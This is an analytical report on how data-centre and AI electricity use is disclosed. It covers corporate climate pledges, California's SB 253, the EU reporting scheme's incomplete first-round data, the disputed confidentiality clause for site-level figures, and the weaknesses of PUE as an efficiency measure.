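Companies can change the climate targets they set for themselves. Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, but its total emissions have since risen by 62 per cent, even by the market-based method. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) traces how the largest companies reworded their pledges, calling goals "moonshots" and comparing each year with the last instead of with a fixed baseline. In November 2026, Amazon set a new goal for the carbon intensity of its operations. *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) links this goal to the growing power demand of the company's data centres. Because intensity is a ratio, Amazon could meet the goal while its emissions grew.

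European cloud and data-centre companies and their trade associations launched the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact in January 2021. It was meant to be firmer than individual company pledges, with common targets and a procedure for checking them. New data centres should reach a PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones when running at full capacity. Signatories should match 75 per cent of their electricity with renewable or hourly carbon-free energy by the end of 2025, and all of it by the end of 2030. They also made commitments on water, server reuse and waste heat. In the first round of checks, 95 per cent of signatories passed.

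A pass has some value because an auditor can check a PUE against meter readings. But it is weak evidence that the Pact changed any operator's behaviour, because the companies wrote the targets themselves and an operator that expected to fail didn't have to sign. The efficiency target also wasn't very demanding for the biggest companies, given that Microsoft's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.17 worldwide in 2025.

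The energy target permits annual matching, so the 500 GWh site would meet the 2025 level with certificates for 375 GWh, regardless of what fuel nearby power stations were burning. If the site doubled its consumption, it would still meet the target by buying twice as many certificates. Above all, passing does not oblige an operator to publish its electricity consumption, so a government that knew only the pass rate could not tell whether the signatories used 10 TWh or 100 TWh.

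### Laws that cover the whole company

California's Senate Bill 253 is one of two laws that make parts of this voluntary reporting mandatory. It applies to companies, public or private, that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. State regulators promised leniency in the first year for companies that reported the data they already had. The law covers the large cloud companies and the largest AI developers, whose revenue exceeds the threshold.

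The law will reveal less about developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic than one might expect. A company that owns servers in a rented colocation building, as Google does, counts their electricity under scope 2. A developer that rents the servers themselves is buying a service, so the emissions normally belong in its scope 3. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore correctly report scope 2 emissions for little more than its offices and any servers it runs itself. Emissions from the rented computing should appear in 2027, but within the broad category of purchased goods and services, and possibly as an estimate based on spending. The law does not require companies to report their electricity use in megawatt-hours.

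The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires more disclosure, but lawmakers cut it back in 2025 and 2026, and it now covers far fewer companies. It applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. Most newly covered companies will first report in 2028, on the 2027 financial year, and non-European groups with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU will start a year later. The reporting standards include energy consumption and both location-based and market-based scope 2 emissions.

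Both laws require reporting for the company or group as a whole. A cloud company could comply fully with both by publishing a worldwide electricity total with no breakdown by country. The cuts to the directive also dropped the plan for industry-specific standards, which might have required data-centre companies to report in more detail.

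## The European Union's mandatory reporting scheme and its first results

The EU reporting scheme has applied to individual data centres since 2024, whereas California's law and the EU's corporate directive apply to whole companies. It is therefore probably the closest existing model for a law on AI's electricity use. By the official estimate, about a third of the EU's data centres reported in the first round, and many submitted figures that cannot be right.

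### What operators have to report

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive (Directive 2023/1791) obliges member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish information about their sites. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what operators must send to the database and how they must measure it. Because a regulation binds companies directly, while a directive works through national laws, the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) told operators that they had to meet the first deadline even if their government had not yet passed a law implementing the directive.

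The reporting duty applies from 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed IT power, which includes servers, storage and network equipment. Equipment of that size would use 4.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year at full load. An operator that cannot determine the installed power may report the rated load instead, which is the most that the building's power supply and cooling can support, but it must state which figure it used. In a new building that is still half empty, the rated load can be much higher than the installed power.

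This threshold is awkward to enforce. To find out whether a site had reached 500 kW, an inspector would have to add up the ratings of the machines inside, including those belonging to tenants. A threshold in megawatt-hours would be easier to enforce, because the inspector could check the utility's bill.

Each site needs its own return, which contains 24 indicators as well as the site's name, owner, municipality, type and opening date. Eighteen indicators concern energy and sustainability, including installed power, total energy consumption, energy used by IT equipment, water, reused waste heat and renewable energy by source. Two cover the capacity of servers and storage equipment, and four cover data traffic.

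The measuring rules are fairly strict. Operators measure total energy where each supply, including any backup generator, enters the data centre, so the figure covers electricity that the utility's meter misses. They measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies. They must also keep a record of their measurement points and devices for ten years, so an auditor could inspect it.

One rule could distort the totals as more operators build their own power plants. For a plant that produces both electricity and heat, the operator reports the fuel burned if the plant lies inside the data centre's system boundary, but the electricity and heat delivered if it lies outside. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh of electricity, and none of the heat, from a plant that turns 40 per cent of its gas into electricity. It would report 250 GWh with the plant inside the boundary and 100 GWh with it outside.

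None of the 24 indicators shows how much electricity went to AI. The regulation recognises enterprise, colocation and co-hosting data centres. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides the servers as well as the building. An AI developer that rents servers is a customer under these definitions and does not have to report anything.

### Deadlines and the route to the database

The first returns, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. Since then, returns for each calendar year have been due by 15 May of the next. Operators report through a national scheme if their member state has one, and otherwise report directly to the EU database. The Commission and national authorities can see every return in their territory, but the public gets only national and EU aggregates because the regulation makes the figures for individual sites confidential.

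The regulation gave operators time to adapt. In the first round, they could leave out most of the energy and water figures if they explained their technical reasons. In the first two rounds, colocation operators that could not get full data on their tenants' servers and storage could give partial data and estimate the share of floor space it covered. According to EUDCA, the duty to report on this equipment applies only to machines installed after 6 June 2024. Operators could use neither exception in the third round, due in May 2026.

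### Who reported in the first round

The consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute assessed the first round of reporting for the European Commission. Their study, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), covers returns received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. By then, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35 per cent) had reported.

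| | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share | Reported energy use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 4.61 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 2.42 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 0.57 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 0.60 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 1.41 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 0.35 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 0.64 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 14.09 |

The study team had no usable returns from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges that the team could not combine with the rest. Germany and France together supplied 61 per cent of all returns, so an "EU average" from this database mostly describes those two countries.

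Germany's high share may be partly due to its own law. The Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 set the reporting threshold at 300 kW, and 57 of the German returns came from sites below the EU's 500 kW threshold. The act also requires data centres that open before July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, so their operators need to measure their energy use anyway.

Ireland had some of the least complete reporting among countries with many data centres. The 18 Irish sites that reported used 1.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023. Microsoft's Dublin sites alone used 1.3 TWh in the year to June 2025, according to the company's fact sheet. Even allowing for growth between the two periods, the database must have missed most of the electricity that Irish data centres used.

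### Why the compliance rate is itself an estimate

Only 608 of the 770 sites were known to have at least 500 kW of installed power. Another 101 were smaller, and there was no usable figure for the rest. The study's breakdown by size adds up to 597 sites above the threshold, not 608. If only the 608 are counted, the share of the estimated 2,199 sites falls to 28 per cent.

The figure of 2,199 is uncertain. The team took it mainly from Data Center Map, an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and added figures from national associations. The directory concentrates on colocation, so it probably misses many data centres that companies run for themselves, which made up 29 per cent of the sites that reported. But it also includes sites below 500 kW, which had no duty to report, and the team could not find out how many.

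The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions. Compliance would be about 35 per cent if a fifth of the estimated sites were below the threshold, the same share as among those that reported, and 55 per cent if half were. The German share falls from 73 to 63 per cent if the total comes from another directory, Cloudscene, which the study uses in a worked example. By August 2026 Data Center Map listed almost 2,800 sites in the EU, according to Eunews (2026). Some opened after the first reporting round, but the growth also shows how easily the total used to calculate compliance can change.

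The number of reporting sites is a poor measure of coverage because sites differ so much in size. The 241 reporting sites below 1 megawatt (MW) had a combined installed power of at most 190 MW, about 5 per cent of the database total. Only 55 sites reported more than 10 MW. Missing one AI campus would matter far more than missing a hundred server rooms, so a compliance rate weighted by electricity use would be more useful to a grid planner. A threshold of 1 MW would have exempted about a third of the sites that gave their size, with little loss of information.

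### Why most sites did not report

Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data, and no government could give the study team full information on how many data centres it had. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline but eventually supplied 420 of the 770 returns, so excluding late data might have removed more than half of the database.

Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, called the Irish result "outrageous" in the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. The government department responsible welcomed the study and noted that no member state had supplied full information. Ireland already had metered data and official statistics on data centres' share of its electricity, but it lacked a working system for collecting reports from individual sites.

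At a workshop for people involved in the scheme, three-quarters of the 71 who answered rated the reporting website difficult or fairly difficult to use. Operators complained of login failures, unclear definitions and missing buttons in some browsers, and companies with many sites had trouble with bulk uploads. These are ordinary faults in a new system, and the Commission can fix them without changing the law.

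#### The colocation gap

Reporting is harder for colocation sites, which made up 54 per cent of those that reported. The regulation makes the operator solely responsible for reporting, even on servers that belong to its tenants. It suggests that operators set up an anonymous internal system to collect tenants' data, but it does not oblige tenants to respond. Contracts between operators and tenants also often include confidentiality clauses.

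The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies and advises data centres, wrote that this requirement "has proved to be unworkable", partly because there was no agreed way to measure a server's capacity. Equinix, a large colocation company, gave its tenants advice that would have led them to report the wrong quantities. It told them to report transactions per second per watt, which measures efficiency rather than capacity, and to count the storage devices inside their servers, although the regulation covers dedicated storage equipment. Another operator told the Uptime Institute that it was considering sending tenants a general letter in the hope that none would reply.

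Server capacity is also the indicator that could have revealed the most about AI, because a large accelerator capacity would at least suggest that a site was used for AI. However, the study team thought that the indicator was probably too vague and that it failed to capture the performance of GPU servers. The Uptime Institute recommended that operators report GPU servers separately from standard ones and name the measure used for each.

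Colocation does not explain missing electricity figures, because the operator can measure both total and IT energy without its tenants' help. Only six of the 24 indicators, those on server and storage capacity and on data traffic, clearly depend on equipment that the tenants control. In Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute likewise said that colocation mainly affects IT data, while figures for electricity and water are easier to get. A better rule would require tenants to report server data, since they are the ones who have it. AI developers with their own servers in rented buildings would then have to report for the first time.

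#### Penalties

The regulation contains no penalties, so any fine must come from national law. The European Commission's study notes that some national frameworks include penalties for not reporting, but it gives no amounts and records no fine. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels and has followed the scheme closely, wrote in 2025 that it knew of no consequences for operators that did not report.

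A fine would not have to be large to persuade an operator to report. In a small survey of operators, about 40 per cent said their returns took less than two hours to complete, and about 40 per cent said more than eight. Installing meters costs more, but a site with a PUE figure already has them. The median reporting site used 8 GWh a year, which would cost €800,000 at €100 per megawatt-hour. A fine of €50,000 would be about 6 per cent of that.

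An authority can impose such a fine only if it knows that the data centre exists. Without a register of data centres, an operator that had never reported was unlikely to receive even a reminder. Governments could build a register from the records of grid companies, which know every customer with a large connection. This would probably improve compliance more than raising the penalty would.

### Checking the reported figures against each other

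The study gives the mean and the median of each indicator, which makes a simple test possible. Dividing the energy that the IT equipment used by the most it could have used in a year gives its utilisation:

Utilisation = IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours).

With the means, this gives

15,457,020 kWh ÷ (17,075 kW × 8,760 h) = 10 per cent.

With the medians, it gives

5,378,639 kWh ÷ (1,287 kW × 8,760 h) = 48 per cent.

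A grid planner would conclude from the first figure that data centres leave nine-tenths of their installed power unused, and from the second that they leave about half unused. Neither figure is a proper average of the sites' utilisation, because the site with the median power may not be the one with the median energy use, but a gap this large suggests an error in the data.

The error is probably in the mean installed power. About 723 sites gave a usable figure, and at an average of 17,075 kW their total would be 12,300 MW. That is more than three times the 3,739 MW total in the study's own annex. It also exceeds the industry's 2023 estimate of 10,539 MW for the whole of Europe, reported in DCNN's *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report*. By contrast, the total energy use implied by the mean is within about 5 per cent of the published total.

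A single unit error could explain the whole discrepancy. If the operator of an 8.6 MW site entered its power in watts in a field meant for kilowatts, the database would record 8,600 MW. The study team suspected that operators had confused units in some other fields. It may have removed an entry like this from the total but left it in the mean.

The annex makes a third calculation possible. Dividing total energy by PUE gives the IT energy, and dividing that by the most the installed equipment could use gives the following results:

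| | Installed IT power (MW) | Total energy (GWh) | Average PUE | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 947 | 4,609 | 1.39 | 40% |
| Ireland | 316 | 1,412 | 1.18 | 43% |
| France | 1,311 | 2,417 | 1.55 | 14% |
| Greece | 1.8 | 37 | 1.63 | 145% |
| EU total | 3,739 | 14,088 | 1.36 | 32% |

The German and Irish results are close to the one from the medians and look believable. The Greek result is impossible, since equipment cannot use more energy than it would at full power all year. The likely reason is that the two columns cover different sets of sites. All six Greek sites reported their energy consumption, but only four reported a usable figure for installed power.

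The French result is possible but odd. If French equipment used the same share of its installed power as German equipment, about 445 MW would account for that much energy, a third of the power operators reported. Some French operators may have made unit errors, or they may have reported the rated load of buildings that were still filling up, as the regulation allows when installed power is unknown, but the published totals do not show which.

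The operator behind Croatia's single return may have calculated its total energy use instead of reading a meter. The return lists 0.88 MW of installed power and 7.71 GWh of total energy, which is what 0.88 MW would use running constantly for the 8,760 hours in a year. The match could also be a coincidence.

The study team ran its own checks, some of them very weak. One passed a site if its annual energy use in kWh was a larger number than its installed power in kW. A site would fail only if it used less energy in a year than it would in one hour at full power. Although 97 per cent of sites passed, this is weak evidence that their figures were accurate. About 21 sites failed, almost certainly because of unit errors.

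A stricter check divided each site's energy by its installed power to get the number of hours it would have run at full load. The team flagged 183 sites, mostly because their results fell below 50 hours or above the 8,760 hours in a year. Overall, it judged 76.8 per cent of the returns reliable and 151 sites potentially unreliable. Since more sites than that had failed this one check, the overall assessment must have passed some of them or left some out. The study's conclusion that around 80 per cent of the data is accurate seems too generous.

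Automatic checks could easily have caught many of these errors when operators entered their data. The EU's reporting software had none in the first round, so an operator could enter more energy for its IT equipment than for the whole building, and Hinterholzer says that some did. The software could also reject any return in which the IT equipment used more energy than its installed power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The Commission plans to add such checks, with warnings for unlikely values and firm limits for impossible ones.

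The renewable energy figures need the same caution. The study gives an average renewable share of 86 per cent, nearly twice the EU grid's 45 per cent. Guarantees of origin accounted for 70 per cent of the renewable electricity that operators claimed, power purchase agreements for almost all the rest, and on-site generation for only 0.2 per cent. The average leaves out every site that reported no renewable energy, which pushes it up. About 30 sites claimed more renewable energy than the total energy they consumed.

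### The second and third rounds

Hinterholzer expected more operators to take part in later rounds and to send better data. The Dutch returns for 2024, due in May 2025, support only the first expectation. According to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 Dutch sites reported, 24 more than a year earlier. Estimates of the number of data centres in the Netherlands range from 184 to 289, so between 36 and 57 per cent of them reported.

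However, 27 per cent of the Dutch sites that reported gave neither total nor IT energy use. These sites had 48 per cent of the reported floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the sites that did. If electricity use is roughly proportional to floor space, the Dutch total covers only about half of the electricity that the reporting sites used. The exception for technical difficulties had expired by then. A count of returns would show progress, even though energy use, the scheme's most important figure, was missing for nearly half the reported floor space.

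These gaps are visible because the Netherlands publishes its data more openly than any other member state, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The Dutch figures may therefore look worse than those of countries that publish less. Elsewhere, the public mostly has to rely on aggregated data from the European Commission's online dashboard. The Uptime Institute also found that confidentiality concerns had compromised the second round of reporting more widely.

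The third round, for 2025, was due in May 2026. On 21 September 2026 the Commission issued a report on the energy efficiency of data centres, listed as COM(2026) 500 in InfoEUROPA's *Eficiencia energética de los centros de datos en la UE* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a rating scheme the same day, and that the first labels for individual sites should appear in 2027. The Commission also opened a consultation on minimum performance standards, which runs until 14 December.

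The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, opposes minimum standards for now because it thinks the EU first needs reliable data from several reporting rounds. The first round's data supports this argument, since a PUE limit based on returns with so many errors could be set at the wrong level. But if poor data delays standards, companies that dislike standards have a reason to send poor data or none. The Commission could remove the reason not to report by treating a site that does not report as if it had failed the standard.

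ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to propose legislation on minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal should appear before the study is finished. By then the Commission should have the returns for 2026, which are due in May 2027.

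## Confidentiality of site-level figures

Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation keeps the figures for individual sites from the public. Yet in the memorandum accompanying the regulation, the European Commission wrote that consumers, as well as industry and governments, need reliable information from data centres.

### How the clause entered the regulation

The Commission circulated a first draft of the regulation in December 2023 and took comments until mid-January. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that this draft already provided for publication "in aggregated form". Microsoft and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE then each proposed the same additional article, which classified all information on individual data centres as confidential. The Commission adopted the regulation in March 2024 with this article included almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's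 *Copy, paste, govern* compares the texts and finds the same near-verbatim match in recital 12, which gives the reason for the confidentiality.

The new article mattered because of access requests. The Commission had never planned to publish figures for each site, but one EU law lets anyone request documents held by the EU institutions, and another lets anyone request environmental information held by national authorities. Article 5(5) declares every site's figures commercially confidential for the purposes of both laws. DIGITALEUROPE had told the Commission it was worried about "access requests from competitors and NGOs".

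The clause also requires national authorities that collect the returns through their own reporting schemes to keep them confidential, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024). In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all figures for individual sites.

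When Schmidt and Joyner published their findings in April 2026, an EU official told them anonymously that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the Commission had received many comments on it. A Commission spokeswoman, Anna-Kaisa Itkonen, denied on the record that the Commission had copied lobbyists' text, as reported in The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The official was right that the Commission always meant to publish only aggregates, but the bar on access requests came from industry. However, the consultation drew far more than two submissions, and Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by barristers, points out that the Commission rejected other suggestions from both Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE. The barristers found no detailed explanation of why it accepted the bar on access requests.

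### Whether the clause is lawful

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish information, except where the law protects it as a trade secret or as confidential. It also requires the European Commission to set up a database that is open to the public in aggregated form. The Commission concluded from these two provisions, in recital 12 of the regulation, that it had to keep the reported figures confidential.

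Article 5(5) of the delegated regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep site-level figures in the database confidential, but it doesn't settle what operators must publish themselves. Under recital 6, operators are still expected to publish the figures for each of their sites. The directive's exception for trade secrets would also be pointless if every figure were a trade secret. A government could perhaps still require operators to post their figures on their own websites, since Article 5(5) doesn't bind operators. They would presumably answer that the clause has made the figures confidential, so the directive's exception covers them. A delegated regulation cannot override the directive it implements, so a court would have to decide whether the clause conflicts with the directive.

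The other legal objection rests on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that binds the EU and its member states. Under the convention, an authority may withhold commercial information to protect a legitimate economic interest, but it has to read that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-266/09 that authorities must do this weighing for each request. Legislators may set criteria to help authorities but may not do the weighing in advance.

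The convention's compliance committee took the same view of a Slovak directive on nuclear information, which listed whole categories of data as sensitive and gave officials no discretion to release them. Landmark Chambers concludes that Article 5(5) appears inconsistent with both decisions. The parallel is close because Article 5(5) also gives officials no discretion when someone requests a single data centre's electricity use.

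Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam accepted that some of the data might deserve protection, but said authorities should decide case by case. The journalists chose whom to ask, so the scholars' agreement does not show what legal scholars in general think. The objection is strong mainly because it rests on earlier decisions about very similar rules.

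A further argument would remove the need to weigh commercial interests against disclosure, because under EU law those interests cannot justify withholding information on emissions into the environment. Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, relied on this rule in a request to the Commission in February 2026 and cited the Court of Justice's broad interpretation of "emissions" in C-673/13 P. The argument seems weaker for most data centres, because the emissions from their electricity occur at a power station elsewhere, and the court also held in that judgment that information does not qualify merely because it has some link to emissions. It is much stronger for a site with its own gas plant, where the fuel figure in the return can be converted directly into the carbon dioxide released there.

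### Complaints and the 2026 revision

Papaevangelou first asked for site-level figures, for Greece in particular, in July 2025. The Commission extended its deadline, missed the extended one and then invoked Article 5(5). Papaevangelou's second request was for the same data with names replaced by numbers. The Commission replied after another extension, and Papaevangelou later wrote to its transparency unit again.

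*MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, in May 2026. They asked her to delete the clause and to say whether the Commission had ever carried out a legal analysis of it. The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* page lists two cases from July 2026 about the Commission's refusal to release documents, one on data centres' energy and water consumption and the other on lobbying over data centres. The Ombudsman can find maladministration and recommend disclosure, but cannot order it. Only a judgment of the EU courts could remove the clause against the Commission's will, and nobody seems to have brought such a case yet.

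Meanwhile, the Commission was revising the regulation to introduce an energy label for data centres. Its March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), keeps site-level figures confidential except for information that appears on a site's label, "and in the form in which it appears" there. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) lists the main changes in the July version, none of which concerns confidentiality. The Commission published the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September, and it probably contains the same exception.

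The exception is narrow. According to Linklaters, the label grades a site's PUE and water efficiency and gives some information about its energy sources, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse waste heat. None of this shows how many megawatt-hours the site used. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object (Mereu, 2026, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*). They can reject a delegated regulation but cannot amend it, so members of parliament who disliked the clause could have blocked it only by voting down the labels too.

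### What a competitor could learn

Microsoft gave the Commission commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Its commercial argument was that electricity and data-traffic figures would show competitors "where to focus their capital expenditure", because higher figures mean a more active market. But national totals, to which Microsoft did not object, already show which markets are growing.

A better argument is that a competitor could work out how full a particular building is. Suppose a colocation operator advertises 20 MW of capacity for its tenants' equipment, and its published return gives 114 GWh of electricity and a PUE of 1.3. The competitor can calculate

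114,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 1.3 = 10 MW.

If tenants' equipment draws an average of 10 MW at a site advertised at 20 MW, half the building could be empty, and a competitor who knew that would know the operator was under pressure to cut its prices. But the building could also be full of servers that are half busy. German sites in the EU database averaged about 40 per cent of their installed power, so a draw of 10 MW out of 20 doesn't show that any space is vacant. If figures were published with the labels each August, consumption from January of the previous year would also be 19 months old.

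The objection is stronger for AI developers. If one developer occupies a whole campus, the site's electricity use is a fairly good guide to how much computing power that developer has, and competitors might pay well to know it. The figure would reveal nothing about the model or the training method, though, and an AI campus of several hundred megawatts is hard to hide in any case. Whether governments should accept this loss of confidentiality depends on how much weight they give to public knowledge of AI's electricity use, which is the purpose of the disclosure. Disclosure also has support from investors, dozens of whom have asked for site-level energy and water figures, according to AlgorithmWatch.

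The companies' own disclosures are the best evidence against the commercial argument. Publishing figures for each site has apparently not harmed Meta, and Microsoft began publishing a table of its sites two years after telling the Commission that such numbers would help competitors and attackers. Microsoft still leaves out leased data centres, where a landlord or co-tenant may have its own reasons for confidentiality. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it was taking further steps towards openness while protecting confidential business information.

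### Whether publication is dangerous

Most of Microsoft's security argument concerned data traffic, not electricity. An attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could estimate how much traffic would overwhelm it, and one who could see traffic at intervals shorter than a month could check whether an attack had worked. The first risk is plausible, but the second does not arise because the adopted regulation collects figures for a whole calendar year. The March 2026 draft also deletes the traffic indicators, because some operators found them hard to report and the label does not use them. That removes most of Microsoft's concern, but the clause still covers electricity and water.

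The remaining claim is that kilowatt-hours would lead attackers to strategically important sites. For most sites, the figure would probably add little, because a large data centre is a conspicuous building with its own substation, and online directories list thousands of them. The concern is real for a discreet site that holds government data. Microsoft asked who would decide whether such a site qualifies for the directive's exemption for defence and civil protection. The March 2026 draft only partly resolves this fair question, by exempting sites that exclusively serve those purposes. A mixed site would have to report, so its operator should be able to apply for secrecy. When the Commission wrote Article 5(5), it cited only commercial interests, although the Aarhus Convention has a separate exception for public security.

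### Whether operators would stop reporting

According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission's internal position is that operators might stop reporting if it published each site's data. Because operators are legally required to report, this position implies that authorities would not enforce the requirement.

Guaranteeing confidentiality has not led to much reporting so far. With that guarantee in place, about 35 per cent of the estimated number of sites reported in the first round. According to Mereu, a Commission official told journalists in September 2026 that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so that year. The remark is hard to interpret, because 770 is the number of sites that reported in the first round, not the number that had to. Reporting has fallen by half if the official meant half of those 770, but has improved somewhat if the remark referred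 to all the sites the regulation covers.

A low reporting rate under secrecy doesn't show that publication would do better. The Netherlands, the most open member state, offers the closest thing to a test. Its reporting rate was somewhat above the EU average in the first round, and more sites reported in the second, so openness does not seem to have discouraged operators from reporting.

The Dutch sites that left out their energy use in the second round tended to be the larger ones, as one would expect if big operators filled in the form to satisfy the law but withheld the number that mattered. They may have had other reasons, but the Commission's fear has some basis. The remedy is to treat a return without an energy figure as a failure to report, and to fine the operator. If an authority instead keeps every site's figures confidential to win over reluctant operators, it gives up publication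 and still has to pursue those who don't report.

### Ways of releasing the figures

Aggregates are the method the EU uses, and they protect a site only if enough others are in the total. Because only one Croatian data centre reported in the first round, the Croatian "total" in the Commission's study is that site's own consumption, which the regulation is supposed to keep secret. With two sites in a country, the public can't separate them but the operators can. If the published total is 50 GWh and one operator knows that it used 12, the other used

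50 − 12 = 38 GWh.

Statistical offices often refuse to publish a total with fewer than three contributors. They should count companies rather than buildings, since one company may own several. Even three or four contributors may be too few if one of them uses most of the electricity. Suppose four operators use 90, 4, 3 and 3 GWh. The second-largest can subtract its own 4 GWh from the published total of 100 and learn that the largest used at most 96, which is within 7 per cent of the actual figure. Omitting a small country's figure doesn't protect it if the table gives the EU total and every other country's figure, because a reader can find the missing number by subtraction.

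A total that covers enough sites to protect their confidentiality may cover too large an area to be useful. Germany's total protects individual sites fairly well, but a planner in Frankfurt cannot use it to find out how much electricity sites there consume. Totals by city or grid area would be more useful, though many smaller places would fall below the minimum of three.

The authority could publish a range for each site instead. If each band were twice as wide as the last (40 to 80 GWh, 80 to 160 and so on), the colocation site in the example above would fall in the 80 to 160 band. A competitor could then infer only that the tenants' equipment drew between 35 and 70 per cent of the advertised capacity, which is almost useless for setting prices. A local council would still learn that the site uses about 100 GWh a year rather than 10. The operator must still report the exact figure to the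 authority, because ranges do not add up to an exact total, as Estonia's first returns showed.

Delaying publication protects operators less than expected, given how much less useful it makes the figures to others. If electricity use at AI-focused data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50 per cent a year, a two-year-old figure would be less than half of current use and would badly mislead a grid planner. For a conventional data centre whose use is steady, an old figure remains useful to both planners and competitors.

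Researchers could have access to the exact figures even if the public did not. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who estimates the environmental footprint of AI, told Schmidt and Joyner that public information is so limited that "you typically have to bend over backward" to produce any numbers. Replacing names with numbers, as Papaevangelou proposed, works poorly in a small country. Only six Greek sites reported in the first round, and anyone who knew the Greek market could guess which row was the largest data centre. It would be safer to let vetted researchers work on the data in a secure setting and to check their results before release, as statistical offices do with confidential company records. This would improve estimates of the sector's total electricity use, but residents would still have no figure for a nearby site.

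The approach that best fits the case law is to publish figures by default and exempt operators that can justify an exemption. Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act of 2007 works roughly this way for company totals. The regulator publishes the totals of large emitters, and a company that wants a figure withheld must apply and show that publication would reveal a trade secret or damage something of commercial value.

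Such decisions need not always favour disclosure. The European Ombudsman reached opposite results in two disputes over environmental information about EU raw-materials projects. In one, the Ombudsman found that the Commission's refusal to disclose was maladministration and recommended wide access. In the other, after her staff had inspected the documents, she accepted that disclosure would harm the company concerned.

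An authority with several hundred data centres would not have the staff time to consider all 24 indicators for each of them every year. The Court of Justice allows general criteria, so the authority could presume that annual electricity and water use are public and that server capacity is confidential, then examine only the applications that depart from this. It should also publish a list of the exemptions it grants, with the reason for each, because a lenient authority could otherwise restore blanket secrecy by exempting sites individually.

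## Efficiency ratios and the European data-centre label

In September 2026 the European Commission adopted an energy label for data centres that grades each site mainly on its power usage effectiveness (PUE). Many operators already publish this ratio voluntarily, including some that do not disclose their total electricity use. One reason is that PUE alone does not show whether a site draws 1 MW or 300 MW. Large new buildings also tend to score well, so the companies that face the most questions about electricity can report a favourable figure.

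### What PUE leaves out

An operator that installs better chillers or more efficient power supplies lowers its PUE and saves electricity. But the ratio also depends on how much electricity the computers use, which can make it misleading.

Suppose a site uses 80 GWh a year for computing and 20 GWh for overhead. Its PUE is

(80 + 20) ÷ 80 = 1.25.

The operator then buys servers that do the same work on half the electricity. Overhead falls only to 18 GWh, because pumps, transformers and lights use much of their power whatever the load. The PUE becomes

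(40 + 18) ÷ 40 = 1.45.

The site's total consumption has fallen by 42 per cent, yet its rating would drop from class B to class D on the EU scale. The operator would probably fill the freed space with more servers, and the PUE would improve again as consumption rose back towards 100 GWh.

Wasting electricity can improve the ratio. If the original site left idle servers running and they used another 20 GWh, overhead would rise by about 1 GWh on the same assumptions, and the PUE would improve to 121 ÷ 100 = 1.21.

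The source of the electricity does not affect PUE either. The 100 GWh site's emissions would be about 25 times as high on a grid like Germany's as on one like Sweden's, with a PUE of 1.25 on both.

### How operators can flatter the ratio

Documented cases of an operator deliberately understating its PUE are hard to find, which isn't surprising when authorities keep the underlying readings secret. The known faults in the EU database, such as returns that imply an impossible PUE below 1.0, look more like mistakes. But the measuring rules allow operators several legitimate ways to report a lower figure.

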